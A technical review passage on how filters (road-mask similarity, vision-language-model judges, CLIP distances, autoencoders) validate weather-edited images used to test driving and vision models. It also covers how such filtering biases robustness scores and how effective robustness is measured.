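Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, used OC-TSS as a filter in closed-loop tests. They placed an image editor between a driving simulator and a driving model. The simulator calculated the car's movement as usual, while the model saw the same road in a desert or a dust storm. They compared three strategies:

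- *Instruction-editing* redraws the whole picture from a written instruction.
- *Inpainting* copies the road unchanged, using an exact mask from the simulator, and repaints everything else.
- *Inpainting with refinement* then partly redraws the whole picture, guided by the original edges, so that the road blends in better.

To set the threshold, the team sorted 150 simulator pictures by hand into straight roads, left turns and right turns. They measured the similarity within and between these groups and chose a cautious limit of 0.9. The filter then rejected about 48 percent of the instruction-edited images, 12 percent of the refined ones and under 1 percent of the inpainted ones. The paper's validity rates of 52 to 99 percent are the shares that passed this filter, so "valid" means only that the road mask hardly changed. Inpainting copies the road, so its 99 percent rate was almost guaranteed.

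The team also checked the filter against human judgement. They showed people 108 pairs of original and edited images, half of which the filter had accepted, and asked whether the road had the same shape and direction. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed on 87 of the pairs:

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Filter accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Filter rejected | 16 | 20 |

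The paper counts a false positive when the filter accepts an image whose road people judged to be different. This happened in three of the 87 pairs, which gives the paper's headline figure of 3 percent. Other rates are more useful to a tester. The filter accepted 13 percent of the 23 pairs with a different road, and these made up 6 percent of the 51 pairs it accepted. It also rejected a quarter of the 64 pairs with the same road.

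Counting the disputed pairs makes the rejections look even less reliable. The filter rejected 54 pairs in the full sample. People agreed that the road had changed in only 20 of them and could not agree on another 18. Losing good images matters little if the editor can quickly make more, but it can bias an estimate of how often a model fails.

For the driving tests, the team combined nine conditions, three strategies and four driving models, which made 108 simulations. Diffusion models took between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds per image, so the team trained faster GANs to imitate their output in about 12 milliseconds. The simulations produced 600 failures, meaning collisions or departures from the lane:

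| Driving model | Instruction-editing | Inpainting | Inpainting with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 107 | 12 | 4 |
| Chauffeur | 104 | 11 | 14 |
| Epoch | 151 | 41 | 28 |
| Vision transformer | 49 | 33 | 46 |
| Total | 411 | 97 | 92 |

More than two-thirds of the failures came from instruction-editing. In a separate survey, people rated images from this strategy the least realistic of the three, although every edited image in the survey had passed the filter. Baresi and colleagues suggest that their unrealistic appearance may have misled the driving models. They also note that these images were the furthest from the training data, so the experiment can't show how much poor realism contributed to the failures.

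The strategy also changes which model looks best. The vision transformer had the fewest failures with instruction-editing and the most with refinement. A tester who used only one strategy could rank it the most or least robust of the four models, depending on the strategy, and the images would have passed the filter in both cases.

The human ratings also apply only indirectly to the driving tests, because people rated pictures from the diffusion models, while the driving models were tested on the faster networks' imitations. The team left out rain and snow because a slippery road can change the correct steering angle.

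### What a road mask leaves out

A mask records where the road is but not how it looks, so an image can pass a segmentation check with rain drawn as grey lines, shadows that point towards the sun, or a dry road under a stormy sky. Fog that is equally thick at every distance also passes if the segmentation network can still find the road.

Comparing road masks can miss changes to objects too. Suppose a van hides 500 pixels of road, and an editor deletes the van. The road mask grows from 10,000 pixels to 10,500, so the similarity is 0.95 and the image passes. This may be harmless when testing a lane-keeping model, but not when testing an object detector.

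Baresi and colleagues partly addressed this problem when they tested InterFuser, a driving system for city streets. They checked pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights as well as the road, and required each class to score at least 0.9. The edited scenes led to 25 red-light violations and three collisions with vehicles, none of which occurred in the unedited scenes. Small objects can still disappear unnoticed even when each class is scored separately. If the pedestrians in a scene cover 1,000 pixels and an editor removes a distant one who covers 40, the score is still 0.96.

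The segmentation network can also make mistakes in bad weather. In heavy fog it may miss the far end of the road even though the edit left it in place, and the filter will then reject a good image. Using the same network on the original and edited pictures cancels out mistakes it makes in both, but only the edited picture has fog. The team set the filter's threshold using unaltered simulator pictures, which don't reveal this problem. Images that the segmentation network gets wrong may also be hard for the driving model, since both have to find the road. The filter could therefore remove some of the most informative tests.

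### A jury of three models

Ruck and colleagues tried to assess the weather itself. They took 40 clear-day photographs from ACDC, the driving dataset that *A-BDD* also used, and added fog, rain, snow or night to each with six methods. Two were the rule-based libraries imgaug and Albumentations, and four were image editors: OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen Image Edit Plus and Flux Kontext.

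Three vision-language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as judges. Each compared the original image with the altered one and accepted the altered image only if it judged the condition realistic and the rest of the scene unchanged. The team asked for a yes or no because language models tend to bunch numerical scores around a few values. With 40 images, four conditions and three judges, each method received 480 verdicts.

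Qwen had the highest acceptance rate, 94.8 percent, followed by Gemini with 90.2, OpenAI with 85.8 and Flux with 62.6. imgaug reached 26.3 percent and Albumentations 24.2. The judges also assessed 40 real photographs of each condition:

| Condition | Real photographs | Qwen | Better rule-based library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 99.2% | 97.5% | 64% |
| Rain | 93.3% | 93.3% | 19% |
| Snow | 91.7% | 92.5% | 8% |
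| Night | 100% | 95.8% | 16% |

Simple rules did best on fog, where a uniform haze can look passable. The judges accepted Qwen's snow more often than real snow, but only by one verdict out of 120.

The comparison with real photographs is also less direct than it looks in the table. The judges saw each real photograph alone and assessed only the weather, but for altered ones they also checked the content and were told that the picture was an edit. Both differences probably made the test harder for edits. On the other hand, the editors were told to add obvious effects such as heavy rain, whereas some real photographs may show only drizzle or a little snow. A fairer test would show real and edited pictures one at a time, without telling the judges which were which.

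### How much the judges agreed

The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. Like the statistic in Weissl and colleagues' study, it compares actual agreement with chance, but it calculates chance from how often each judge accepts images:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which two judges gave the same verdict, and $p_e$ is the share on which we would expect them to agree if each accepted images at random at its usual rate.

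Claude accepted 75.9 percent of the altered images and Gemini accepted 43.8 percent. At those rates, they would agree on 47 percent of the images by chance (0.759 × 0.438 + 0.241 × 0.562). Their κ of 0.37 means they agreed on about two-thirds. GPT-4o and Gemini had a κ of 0.45. Claude and GPT-4o had the highest κ, 0.69, and agreed on about 88 percent of the images.

Claude and Gemini disagreed on about 34 percent of the images, mostly because Gemini was stricter. Gemini's acceptance rate was 32 points lower than Claude's, so they had to disagree on at least 32 percent. Claude must therefore have accepted nearly every image that Gemini did.

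Gemini alone accepted 85.0 percent of Qwen's images and 62.5 percent of OpenAI's, while the other two judges together accepted 99.7 and 97.5 percent. Both sets of scores put the four editors in the same order. Ruck and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to rank methods, not as absolute measures of quality.

A filter, however, has to accept or reject each image. The judges split on about 42 percent of the altered images. Their acceptance rates imply that a majority vote would accept roughly 70 percent of all the altered images, and a unanimous vote about 40 percent. The study gives no basis for choosing between these rules.

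(On real photographs, κ fell to between 0.13 and 0.33, but this is mostly a quirk of the formula. When judges accept nearly everything, chance agreement is already very high. GPT-4o and Gemini had a κ of only 0.13 on these photographs, although they gave the same verdict on more than 90 percent of them.)

Gemini accepted the highest share of real photographs, 99.4 percent, and the lowest share of altered ones. It may have been the best at detecting signs of editing, or it may have become stricter when told that a picture was edited.

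### Measuring distance from real night scenes

As a second measure, the team compared each altered image with real photographs of the same condition. CLIP, the network behind the CMMD score in *A-BDD*, turns a picture into a list of 768 numbers, **x**. For each condition *k*, the team fitted a normal distribution to the lists from real photographs, with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$. The Mahalanobis distance is

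$$d_k(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{x} - \mu_k)^{\top}\, \Sigma_k^{-1}\, (\mathbf{x} - \mu_k)}.$$

This measures distance relative to the usual spread. If real night photographs typically vary by 2 in some direction, a difference of 6 in that direction counts as 3. The team then subtracted $d_0$, the distance to a distribution fitted to all the bad-condition photographs together:

$$d_{rel}(\mathbf{x}) = d_k(\mathbf{x}) - d_0(\mathbf{x}).$$

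An unusual street is far from both distributions, so the subtraction removes much of its effect. The difference mainly reflects how closely the picture matches one condition, such as night, compared with the others. Lower values mean a closer match, and held-out real photographs averaged between 0.2 and 3.2.

The editors also beat the rule-based libraries on this measure, where lower scores are better. The editors' averages ranged from 46.5 for OpenAI to 99.9 for Flux, while imgaug averaged 201.5 and Albumentations 299.6. But OpenAI had the best score, whereas the judges had ranked it third.

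The two measures disagreed most about night scenes. Even the closest editor, OpenAI, had an average distance of 130.3, compared with 2.0 for real night photographs, yet the judges accepted 95.8 percent of the night scenes from Qwen and Gemini. In the most extreme disagreements, some nearly black pictures from Flux that all three judges rejected had distances between 92 and 142, while some well-lit streets from Gemini and Qwen that all three accepted had distances between 337 and 406.

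Ruck and colleagues think that CLIP's features depend too heavily on overall colour and brightness, so that a black picture would be closer to a night photograph than a street with convincing lamps would be. This explanation is plausible, and a black picture would be useless for a driving test however close its features were to those of a real night photograph. But the team chose these cases because they were extreme, and judged them by eye. On average, Flux's night pictures were further from the real ones than the other editors' were. The editors may also light their streets too brightly, in which case the distance would reflect a real fault that the judges had missed. A tester could check this by comparing an edited street with a real photograph of it at night, since ACDC includes photographs of the same places in good and bad conditions.

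### False weather or missing cars

The judges rejected imgaug's pictures mainly because they looked false, and those from OpenAI's editor mainly because the content had changed. Among the other editors, changes to the scene were the only reason for rejection in 67 percent of the classifications for Qwen, 36 percent for Gemini's editor, and about 1 percent for Flux, which often made night scenes too dark.

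These percentages cover only rejected images, and the judges rejected few of Qwen's. Altered content alone accounted for about 3.5 percent of all verdicts for Qwen and 10 percent for OpenAI. These rates are still high enough to matter in a safety test. If a detector misses 2 percent of cars and an editor has deleted another 3 percent, most of the apparent misses come from the editor.

Rule-based methods don't always preserve the content either. Albumentations' snow effect washed out most of the colour and detail in some pictures. About a third of the classifications for its rejected snow images included both altered content and unrealistic weather.

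The judges may also have missed some deleted objects, because nobody counted the objects before and after each edit. A segmentation check could find many of these deletions, while a vision-language model could reject false-looking weather that leaves the masks unchanged. *HorizonWeaver* (2026), which describes an editor for driving scenes, combines a language model with image comparison in this way. The model first flags edits with distorted shapes or inconsistent lighting. After the editor removes an object, the model checks that it is gone, and a program then compares the edges in that area before and after the edit.

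### Checking the judges against people

Ruck and colleagues did not run a human study to check the judges in their experiment. They cite an earlier survey of image editing in which model scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.72 to 0.94, but warn that this agreement may not hold for added weather.

Other recent studies suggest that such models can be good at checking content. *VisionFoundry* (2026) used one to check whether synthetic training pictures showed what they were meant to. In an audit of 140 pictures, the model accepted one of the 31 wrong ones and rejected 10 of the 109 correct ones. In *GENIUS* (2026), which tests image generators, a model's scores for 100 pictures correlated at about 0.96 with the ratings of five experts. Agreement was much weaker in *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), where a model and human annotators agreed on 66.5 percent of judgements about generated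 images, when chance would give about 50 percent. A tester therefore can't assume that a model that agrees with people on one task will do so on another.

Judging realism is a separate skill. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models with five human experts on questions about generated and real images. Gemini 3 Pro told the two apart correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the best expert. On questions about visual quality, such as blur and malformed objects, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60 percent and the best expert 66 percent, although an open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 75 percent.

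A model that detects generated images better than people do is not necessarily a better filter. If the aim is to keep images that look real to people, the model will reject some that should be kept. Its strictness may help if the aim is to predict how a perception model will behave, because a perception model could react to artefacts that people overlook. The study did not test either use.

It did find an error that matters for both. Some generated pictures failed to show what their prompts had asked for. When the models answered wrongly about these pictures, they chose the requested content about 89 percent of the time, even though they had not seen the prompts. They may have relied on what such scenes usually contain. A weather judge told that a picture should show rain could make the same mistake and accept a grey street with no sign of water.

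Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), two models scored how well images matched their descriptions. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.88 with each other, but their average score had a correlation of 0.72 with a human evaluator's. Some of that gap could be personal taste, since there was only one human evaluator. Still, agreement between two models is poor evidence that people would agree with them.

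Replacing the judges with small models could make the filtering worse. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested whether models changed their driving decisions when an image editor added fog, rain or snow to clear scenes. On a measure of how consistently decisions responded to the weather, PaliGemma 3B scored highest, at 39.3 percent, and Moondream 2B scored 13.4 percent. These scores are only indirect evidence of how well the models would judge realism, because some decisions should stay the same in light rain and a model could notice the weather without acting on it.

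There is less evidence for driving images. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) reports ratings of 150 simulated and 150 real images. On average, people gave the simulated images 3.89 and the real ones 3.98, while two driving models that use language gave them 4.23 and 4.32. The gap between simulated and real was the same for people and models, but averages don't show whether both would reject the same images.

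Training a judge on human ratings of driving scenes is a more direct approach. *WorldLens* (2025) had people rate generated driving videos from 1 to 10, using detailed criteria such as whether the vehicles had the right shape, natural reflections and steady colours from frame to frame, and then trained a vision-language model on the ratings. A similar judge for added weather would need ratings of fog, rain and snow from people who know how each should look at different distances and on different surfaces.

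## What does filtering do to a robustness score?

A failure rate depends on the set of images it is measured on. Filtering, whether by people, autoencoders or language models, makes that set smaller and changes the mix of images in it. The failure rate usually changes as a result, but it doesn't always become more accurate.

### One thousand foggy photographs

Suppose a tester adds fog to 1,000 photographs, and 700 of the results are valid, meaning the correct answer hasn't changed and the fog is realistic enough for the tester's purpose. Model A fails on 70 of the valid images and on 240 of the 300 invalid ones. Its raw failure rate is 31 percent, but its failure rate on valid images is only 10 percent. Only 23 percent of the reported failures are on valid images, so engineers who investigate them will spend most of their time on invalid ones.

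In this example, a neutral filter keeps 90 percent of valid images and 20 percent of invalid ones, whether or not the model fails on them. That leaves 630 valid images with 63 failures and 60 invalid images with 48 failures. The failure rate is 111 in 690, or 16.1 percent. Invalid images make up 9 percent of the filtered set but account for 43 percent of the failures.

A biased filter might keep the same numbers of valid and invalid images, but only 35 of the 70 valid images that A fails on. The rate is then 83 in 690, or 12.0 percent. This is closer to the true 10 percent than the neutral filter's rate, but only because two errors partly cancel. The biased filter is still worse, since it lets in 48 false failures and also throws away 35 genuine ones. If its developers improved it to remove every invalid image, the rate would drop to 35 in 630, or 5.6 percent, about half the true figure.

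Statisticians call this selection bias, and it could easily arise here. Thick fog makes an image both harder for the model and less like the clear streets the filter was trained on, so hiding the model's output from the filter wouldn't prevent the bias.

### The general formula

The failure rate after filtering is

$$R = \frac{v\,p_V\,k_{VF} + (1-v)\,p_I\,k_{IF}}{v\,k_V + (1-v)\,k_I}.$$

Here *v* is the share of images that are valid, and $p_V$ and $p_I$ are the model's failure rates on valid and invalid images. The filter keeps a share $k_V$ of all valid images and $k_I$ of all invalid ones. Of the images the model fails on, the filter keeps a share $k_{VF}$ of the valid ones and $k_{IF}$ of the invalid ones. The biased filter keeps 90% of all valid images ($k_V = 0.9$) but only 50% of the valid images the model fails on ($k_{VF} = 0.5$).

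With a neutral filter, $k_{VF} = k_V$ and $k_{IF} = k_I$, so the result depends only on the ratio of $k_I$ to $k_V$. Discarding many valid images then shrinks the sample but doesn't bias the score, as long as the filter discards a larger share of the invalid ones.

If the filter removes every invalid image, the formula reduces to a rule about odds:

$$\frac{R}{1-R} = \frac{p_V}{1-p_V} \times \frac{k_{VF}}{k_{VP}},$$

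where $k_{VP}$ is the share it keeps of the valid images the model gets right. In the example, the true odds of failure are 1 to 9. The biased filter keeps 50 percent of the valid failures and 94 percent of the valid passes, which cuts the odds to about 1 to 17.

### When the worse model looks better

Suppose model B fails on 105 of the valid images and 60 of the invalid ones. Its failure rate on valid images is 15 percent, which is worse than A's, but its raw rate is only 16.5 percent. The table shows what happens as a neutral filter that always keeps 90 percent of valid images gets better at removing invalid ones.

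| Invalid images kept | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31.0% | 16.5% |
| 50% | 23.5% | 16.0% |
| 20% | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| 10% | 13.2% | 15.2% |
| 0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

A filter that removes 80 percent of the invalid images still leaves the models ranked in the wrong order. The ranking is correct only if the filter removes more than 82.5 percent of the invalid images.

Real filters can fall short of that. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) describes a tool that tests vision-language models by editing a picture, rewording the text that goes with it, or both. Its image filter keeps an edited picture if the picture's learned features are close enough to those of the original. Duan and colleagues had a language model judge whether each edit had changed the correct answer. Based on those judgments, the filter kept 91 percent of the pictures whose answer was unchanged and about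 28 percent of those whose answer had changed. A filter with those rates would give 18.2 percent for A and 15.6 percent for B, so the tester would still choose the wrong model.

### Severity caps and missing effects

Testers who limit severity or drop a whole type of transformation also change the set of test images, which can change the score even if every remaining image is valid. The segmentation model that Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco tested had an average overlap score of 0.66 on unaltered images. Across five levels of artificial fog, its scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.29 and averaged 0.56. If the lowest score belongs to the thickest fog, leaving out that level raises the average to about 0.63, and the apparent drop due to fog shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03. For changes in brightness, the scores ranged only from 0.65 to 0.66, so limiting severity would hardly change the average.

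The capped score fairly describes how the model handles milder fog, but it is misleading as a score for fog in general. Limits that testers base on the range people tolerate create the same problem, because an image that most people misread may still show a condition that a car will meet.

Dropping types of transformation can change the score just as much. In the Udacity driving simulator, Lambertenghi and colleagues' driving model completed between 20 and 100 percent of its runs, depending on the transformation. Their published rates imply an average failure rate of 26 percent over all transformations, 11 percent over noise and blur, and 33 percent over the weather group, which includes brightness and contrast. A team that distrusted artificial weather and tested only noise and blur would therefore report much higher robustness than a team that tested only the weather group.

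Researchers leave out some transformations for reasons unrelated to realism. Lambertenghi and colleagues left out zoom blur because it took 95.6 milliseconds per frame, and the simulator's limit was 33.3.

### When one condition loses more images than another

A filter can also change the score by changing the mix of conditions. In Ruck and colleagues' study, the judges accepted 64 percent of the foggy pictures from the better rule-based library but only 8 percent of the snowy ones. Suppose a test starts with 100 of each, and the model fails on 10 percent of the foggy images and 40 percent of the snowy ones, for an average failure rate of 25 percent. If, within each condition, the filter is equally likely to remove images the model fails on and images it handles correctly, 64 foggy images and 8 snowy ones remain. The average failure rate then falls to 13 percent because most of the remaining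 images are foggy, even though the model's failure rate in each condition is unchanged.

Filters can also accept images from one generator more often than another. On handwritten digits, Riccio and Tonella found that the automatic filter DAIV accepted 35 percent of DeepXplore's images and 97 percent of Sinvad's, while people accepted 81 and 100 percent, respectively. If a test set started with equal numbers from both generators, filtering it with DAIV would leave it almost three-quarters Sinvad. Acceptance can also depend on the subject of the picture. *Generating Synthetic Wildlife Health Data from Camera Trap Imagery* (2026), a study of artificial training images, reports that its quality check passed 78 to 88 percent of grey fox images, depending on the edit, but 50 to 67 percent of raccoon images with severe edits.

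Reporting a separate score for each condition solves most of this problem. To combine the scores, the tester can weight each condition by how often it occurs in use rather than by how many of its images passed the filter.

### Checking failures but not passes

In the example of models A and B, checking only the images a model got wrong removes A's 240 invalid failures but leaves the 60 invalid images that A got right. A then has 70 failures among 760 images, or 9.2 percent. B loses 60 images, so it has 105 failures among 940, or 11.2 percent. The order is correct, but the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 2 because the two scores now describe different sets of images. Dividing by the original 1,000 images instead gives 7.0 and 10.5 percent. Both figures are too low by the same factor, so the ratio between them is still correct.

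VLTest also tests each model on a different set of images, because it uses a seed image only if the model answers correctly before any edit. Models did so on 61 to 84 percent of the seeds, depending on the model and task. This filter makes sense for finding failures that the edit caused, but it means a weak model is tested only on seeds that are easy for it, which can make it look more robust than it is.

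Selecting images because models fail on them also concentrates the bad ones. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this for wrong labels in ImageNet's ordinary photographs. If a share π of all images is bad, a share *c* of the bad images causes failures, and a share *f* of all images causes failures, then the share of failures that are bad is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

For model A, this is 0.3 × 0.8 / 0.31, or 77 percent. In Guo's data, 11.1 percent of all images were mislabelled, compared with 61 percent of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. The problem can get worse as models improve, because they make fewer genuine mistakes. On CIFAR-10, only 0.8 percent of labels were wrong, but among the few images that the strictest combinations of accurate classifiers got wrong, about half were mislabelled.

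Guo also reports scores before and after removing doubtful images. A separate group of 36 models got 22 percent of 5,735 hard images right, and 44 percent of a verified subset of 444. Wrong labels explain part of that difference. But the verified images show only the object in the label, so the subset also leaves out cluttered scenes whose labels are correct. Those scenes may well be harder, in which case leaving them out also raised the score.

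### Invalid images and coverage

Some testers measure coverage as well as failure rates. The idea comes from ordinary software, where a test suite that runs more of the code is usually more thorough. The simplest version for neural networks is neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image.

Invalid images can inflate this number. In an ordinary program, an invalid input usually triggers separate error-handling code, so a tester can tell which coverage came from valid inputs. A neural network has no separate error-handling code, and an invalid image can activate the same units as a valid one.

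Dola and colleagues tested this on eight digit classifiers. They used their autoencoder filter to divide the output of three test generators into valid and invalid images, then calculated four kinds of coverage for each group. In one small network with 52 units, the first 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 units, and adding 100 invalid images raised the total to 42. The valid images from DLFuzz activated 24 units, and the invalid ones added none.

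Invalid images achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72 percent of all the comparisons. That figure includes ties, and a third of the comparisons involve a generator called DeepConcolic, for which the filter rejected every image and left no valid ones to compare. Dola and colleagues also found that invalid images raised total coverage by more than 10 percent in a quarter of cases, which is more informative.

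People could read most of the images this filter rejected in Riccio and Tonella's study, so some of the extra coverage may also have come from readable digits. The experiment shows that coverage can't distinguish the images a filter accepts from those it rejects, but it doesn't show that all the coverage from rejected images is worthless.

The filter's rejection rate also varied widely with the transformation. For handwritten digits, it rejected more than 90 percent of DeepXplore's images with an added patch and under 1 percent of those with small blacked-out squares. Removing the rejected images would therefore nearly eliminate the patch test.

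Dola and colleagues responded by building the filter into the generator, which then searched for images that the classifier misclassified and the autoencoder scored as probable. It produced 5.6 times as many valid handwritten digits as before, and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers. All its images were valid by the autoencoder's standard because the program discarded the rest. A later paper, *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023), replaced neuron coverage with a measure of how much of the variety in realistic inputs a test set includes, so unrealistic images do not raise the score.

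### Repairing images instead of rejecting them

If rejecting bad images changes the test set, a tester could try to repair them instead. In *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*, Amini and Nejati (2024) tried this with simulator images that differed in style from a model's training images. They compared CycleGAN, neural style transfer and their own method, SAEVAE, as ways of translating one style into the other.

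SAEVAE turns an autoencoder filter into a repair tool. First, a variational autoencoder *V* learns to rebuild images of the kind the driving model was trained on. A second network *S* then learns to redraw each simulator image *x* by reducing

$$L = \|S(x) - x\|_1 + \alpha\,\|V(S(x)) - S(x)\|_1.$$

The first term keeps the new picture close to the original, so the road should stay where it is. The second term is the reconstruction error that a filter would use to reject an image. SAEVAE changes the picture until this error falls, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

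Amini and Nejati tested four lane-keeping models. The steering error was 0.245 on images from the same source as the training data and 0.522 on the simulator's images. SAEVAE reduced it to 0.364, closing 57 percent of the gap. They also ran each model on 100 random roads with the translator running as the car drove. Average lane departures fell by 24 to 40 percent, although the drop was not statistically significant for one model, Epoch. Style transfer made departures slightly more frequent for three of the four models.

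Repairing images has an advantage over rejecting them, because all 100 roads stay in the test. A filter that removed the strangest images could also have removed the hardest bends.

The lower failure count is harder to interpret. Amini and Nejati treat the extra failures on untranslated images as errors of the test. That may be right, but the count would also fall if translation smoothed away details that made the road difficult to follow. An outside person inspected the translated images for the offline tests and found them all valid, which shows that the road was still recognisable but not that it was as hard to follow. After SAEVAE translated the lane-keeping images, one measure of variety fell by 33 percent and another stayed the same.

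To check whether translated images could still reveal faults, Amini and Nejati counted the clusters that the test images formed inside each model. With SAEVAE, the count rose from 2 to 104 for the model Dave2 and from 15 to 50 for Epoch. They use clusters as a stand-in for faults, but the method groups all the test images, including those the model handles correctly. A higher count may only mean that the model separates the translated images better.

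Their more useful finding is that, for three of the four models, steering errors on single images became a better guide to lane departures after SAEVAE's translation. If that held more widely, testers could learn more from tests on stored images, which require few resources.

The study provides limited evidence about real photographs for two reasons. The lane-keeping models' training images came from the Udacity simulator, so the translators made one simulator's pictures look like another's. The study also tested an object detector on real street photographs, but even on these the detector's average precision was only about 0.014 out of 1. SAEVAE's small improvement on the simulated versions is therefore weak evidence about a detector that works.

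An image translator meant to make artificial fog more realistic would need photographs of real fog as its target. If its target were photographs of clear, sunny streets, it could remove the fog altogether.

### Reporting a filtered score

The first safeguard is to fix the filter before seeing any results from the models. A tester who adjusts the threshold afterwards can unintentionally settle on the value that gives the expected answer. Duan and colleagues chose their thresholds in a pilot with 20 seeds per task and left those seeds out of the main experiment. Their language-model judge also had to decide whether an edit had preserved the correct answer before it received the tested model's answer. They avoided building the filter on an image encoder that two of the tested models were based on. A filter that shares a model's encoder may misjudge the same pictures as the model, which would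 make its decisions depend on the model's failures.

They also reported that the judge confirmed 81.7 percent of 148,314 apparent failures. In most of the other cases, the edit had changed the correct answer. On three models, counting every apparent failure would overstate the true number by 39 percent without the filters and by 23 percent with them. For edits to either the picture or the text, the filters also raised the number of confirmed failures from 46.2 to 55.1 per 1,000 tests, because fewer tests were wasted. So a good filter can lower a failure rate and still increase the number of genuine failures found in the same number of tests.

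Audits commonly cover the accepted images, but rejected images need checking too, because only they can show which failures the filter removed. *Gen-n-Val* (2025) describes a system that makes training images and uses a vision-language model to reject poor ones. In a manual check of 300 accepted and 300 rejected images, 5.7 percent of the acceptances were wrong, compared with 32 percent of the rejections. One image was rejected because it showed an egg with a cracked shell, and the rules required objects to be intact. The system's developers made the filter strict on purpose, because a bad image harms training more than a missing one. In a robustness test, though, a model might fail on an unusual but valid image like the cracked egg.

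In the foggy example, the biased filter rejects 310 images. A random sample of 100 of them would contain about 23 valid images, and A would fail on about 11 of those. That failure rate of nearly 50 percent, compared with 5.6 percent among the valid images the filter kept, would reveal the bias. Scaling up to all 310 rejected images gives an estimate of 35 missing failures, with a 95 percent range of roughly 20 to 50 because the sample is small.

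Varying the filter's threshold is an easy further check. In the table of models A and B, A's score drops steeply as the filter gets stricter while B's barely changes, which suggests that bad images account for much of A's failure rate. But a stricter filter can also lower a score by removing hard, valid images, and the only way to distinguish the two causes is to audit the rejected images.

The published result should then give the failure rate before and after filtering, and the number of images accepted and rejected for each condition and severity. If the judges can't decide on some images, the filtered rate should be calculated twice, once with those images accepted and once with them rejected. For the 66-classifier result, Guo found that 60 percent of labels were bad if every undecided label was treated as correct, and 63 percent if every one was treated as wrong. In a sample of 200 images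 from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an earlier model misclassified, the annotator was unsure about 60, so the same calculation gave a range of 7 to 37 percent.

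## Do scores on transformed images predict accuracy on real photographs?

Even a carefully filtered score measures accuracy only on transformed images. To find out whether it also predicts accuracy on real photographs, researchers test many models on both kinds of image, using photographs from a different setting than the training data. They then check whether the models that do well on one test also do well on the other.

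Raw scores on transformed images and real photographs can correlate simply because some models are better overall. An excellent classifier will usually beat a poor one on both artificial fog and unfamiliar photographs, even if coping with artificial fog doesn't help with the photographs. The comparison therefore has to control for accuracy on the original, untransformed test images.

### Effective robustness

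Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, measured how much better a model does than its ordinary accuracy would suggest. They call this *effective robustness*:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the changed set. The function β gives the accuracy expected on the changed set from an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. To estimate β, the team took 78 classifiers trained on ImageNet without special robustness techniques, converted their accuracies to a logit scale, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and fitted a straight line.

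Suppose model A scores 80 percent on the standard set and 75 percent on the changed set, while model B scores 90 and 76 percent. B is more accurate on both sets. But if ordinary models with those standard accuracies typically score 69 and 81 percent on the changed set, A's effective robustness is +6 points and B's is −5.

The expected drop in accuracy depends on a model's standard accuracy, so comparing drops alone would be simpler but could mislead. Many models lost 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2, a rebuilt ImageNet test set, but the fitted line predicts a drop of only 8.6 points for a model with 88 percent standard accuracy.

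A training technique can raise effective robustness (ρ) while lowering accuracy on both the original and changed sets, so a high ρ doesn't make a model useful. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist tiny changes designed to fool them had an average ρ of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the changed set than a ResNet-50 without this training.

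### What goes into an ImageNet-C score

The artificial half of the comparison usually comes from ImageNet-C. Its 15 corruptions include the four weather effects described earlier (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and 11 others:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

For each corruption, the tester adds up a model's error rates at the five severities and divides the total by the total for AlexNet, an early neural network. The average of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error. Researchers still use it, for example in *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which proposes a way to make models more robust. Only four of the 15 corruptions represent weather or lighting, so a model can have a good average and still do poorly in fog.

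### 204 classifiers on seven real test sets

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Seven of the test sets contained unmodified images. These included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that an earlier model had misclassified. Two more contained single video frames. The last two used the same videos but counted a model as correct only if it also classified all the similar neighbouring frames correctly.

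The team calculated each model's effective robustness on every test, artificial and real. They then correlated the results across the models that had special training or extra data. This is a selection of the correlations:

| Artificial effect | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Video frames | Neighbouring frames | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average corruption | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
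| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Snow | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.03 |

(The video columns are for ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the smaller of the two video collections.)

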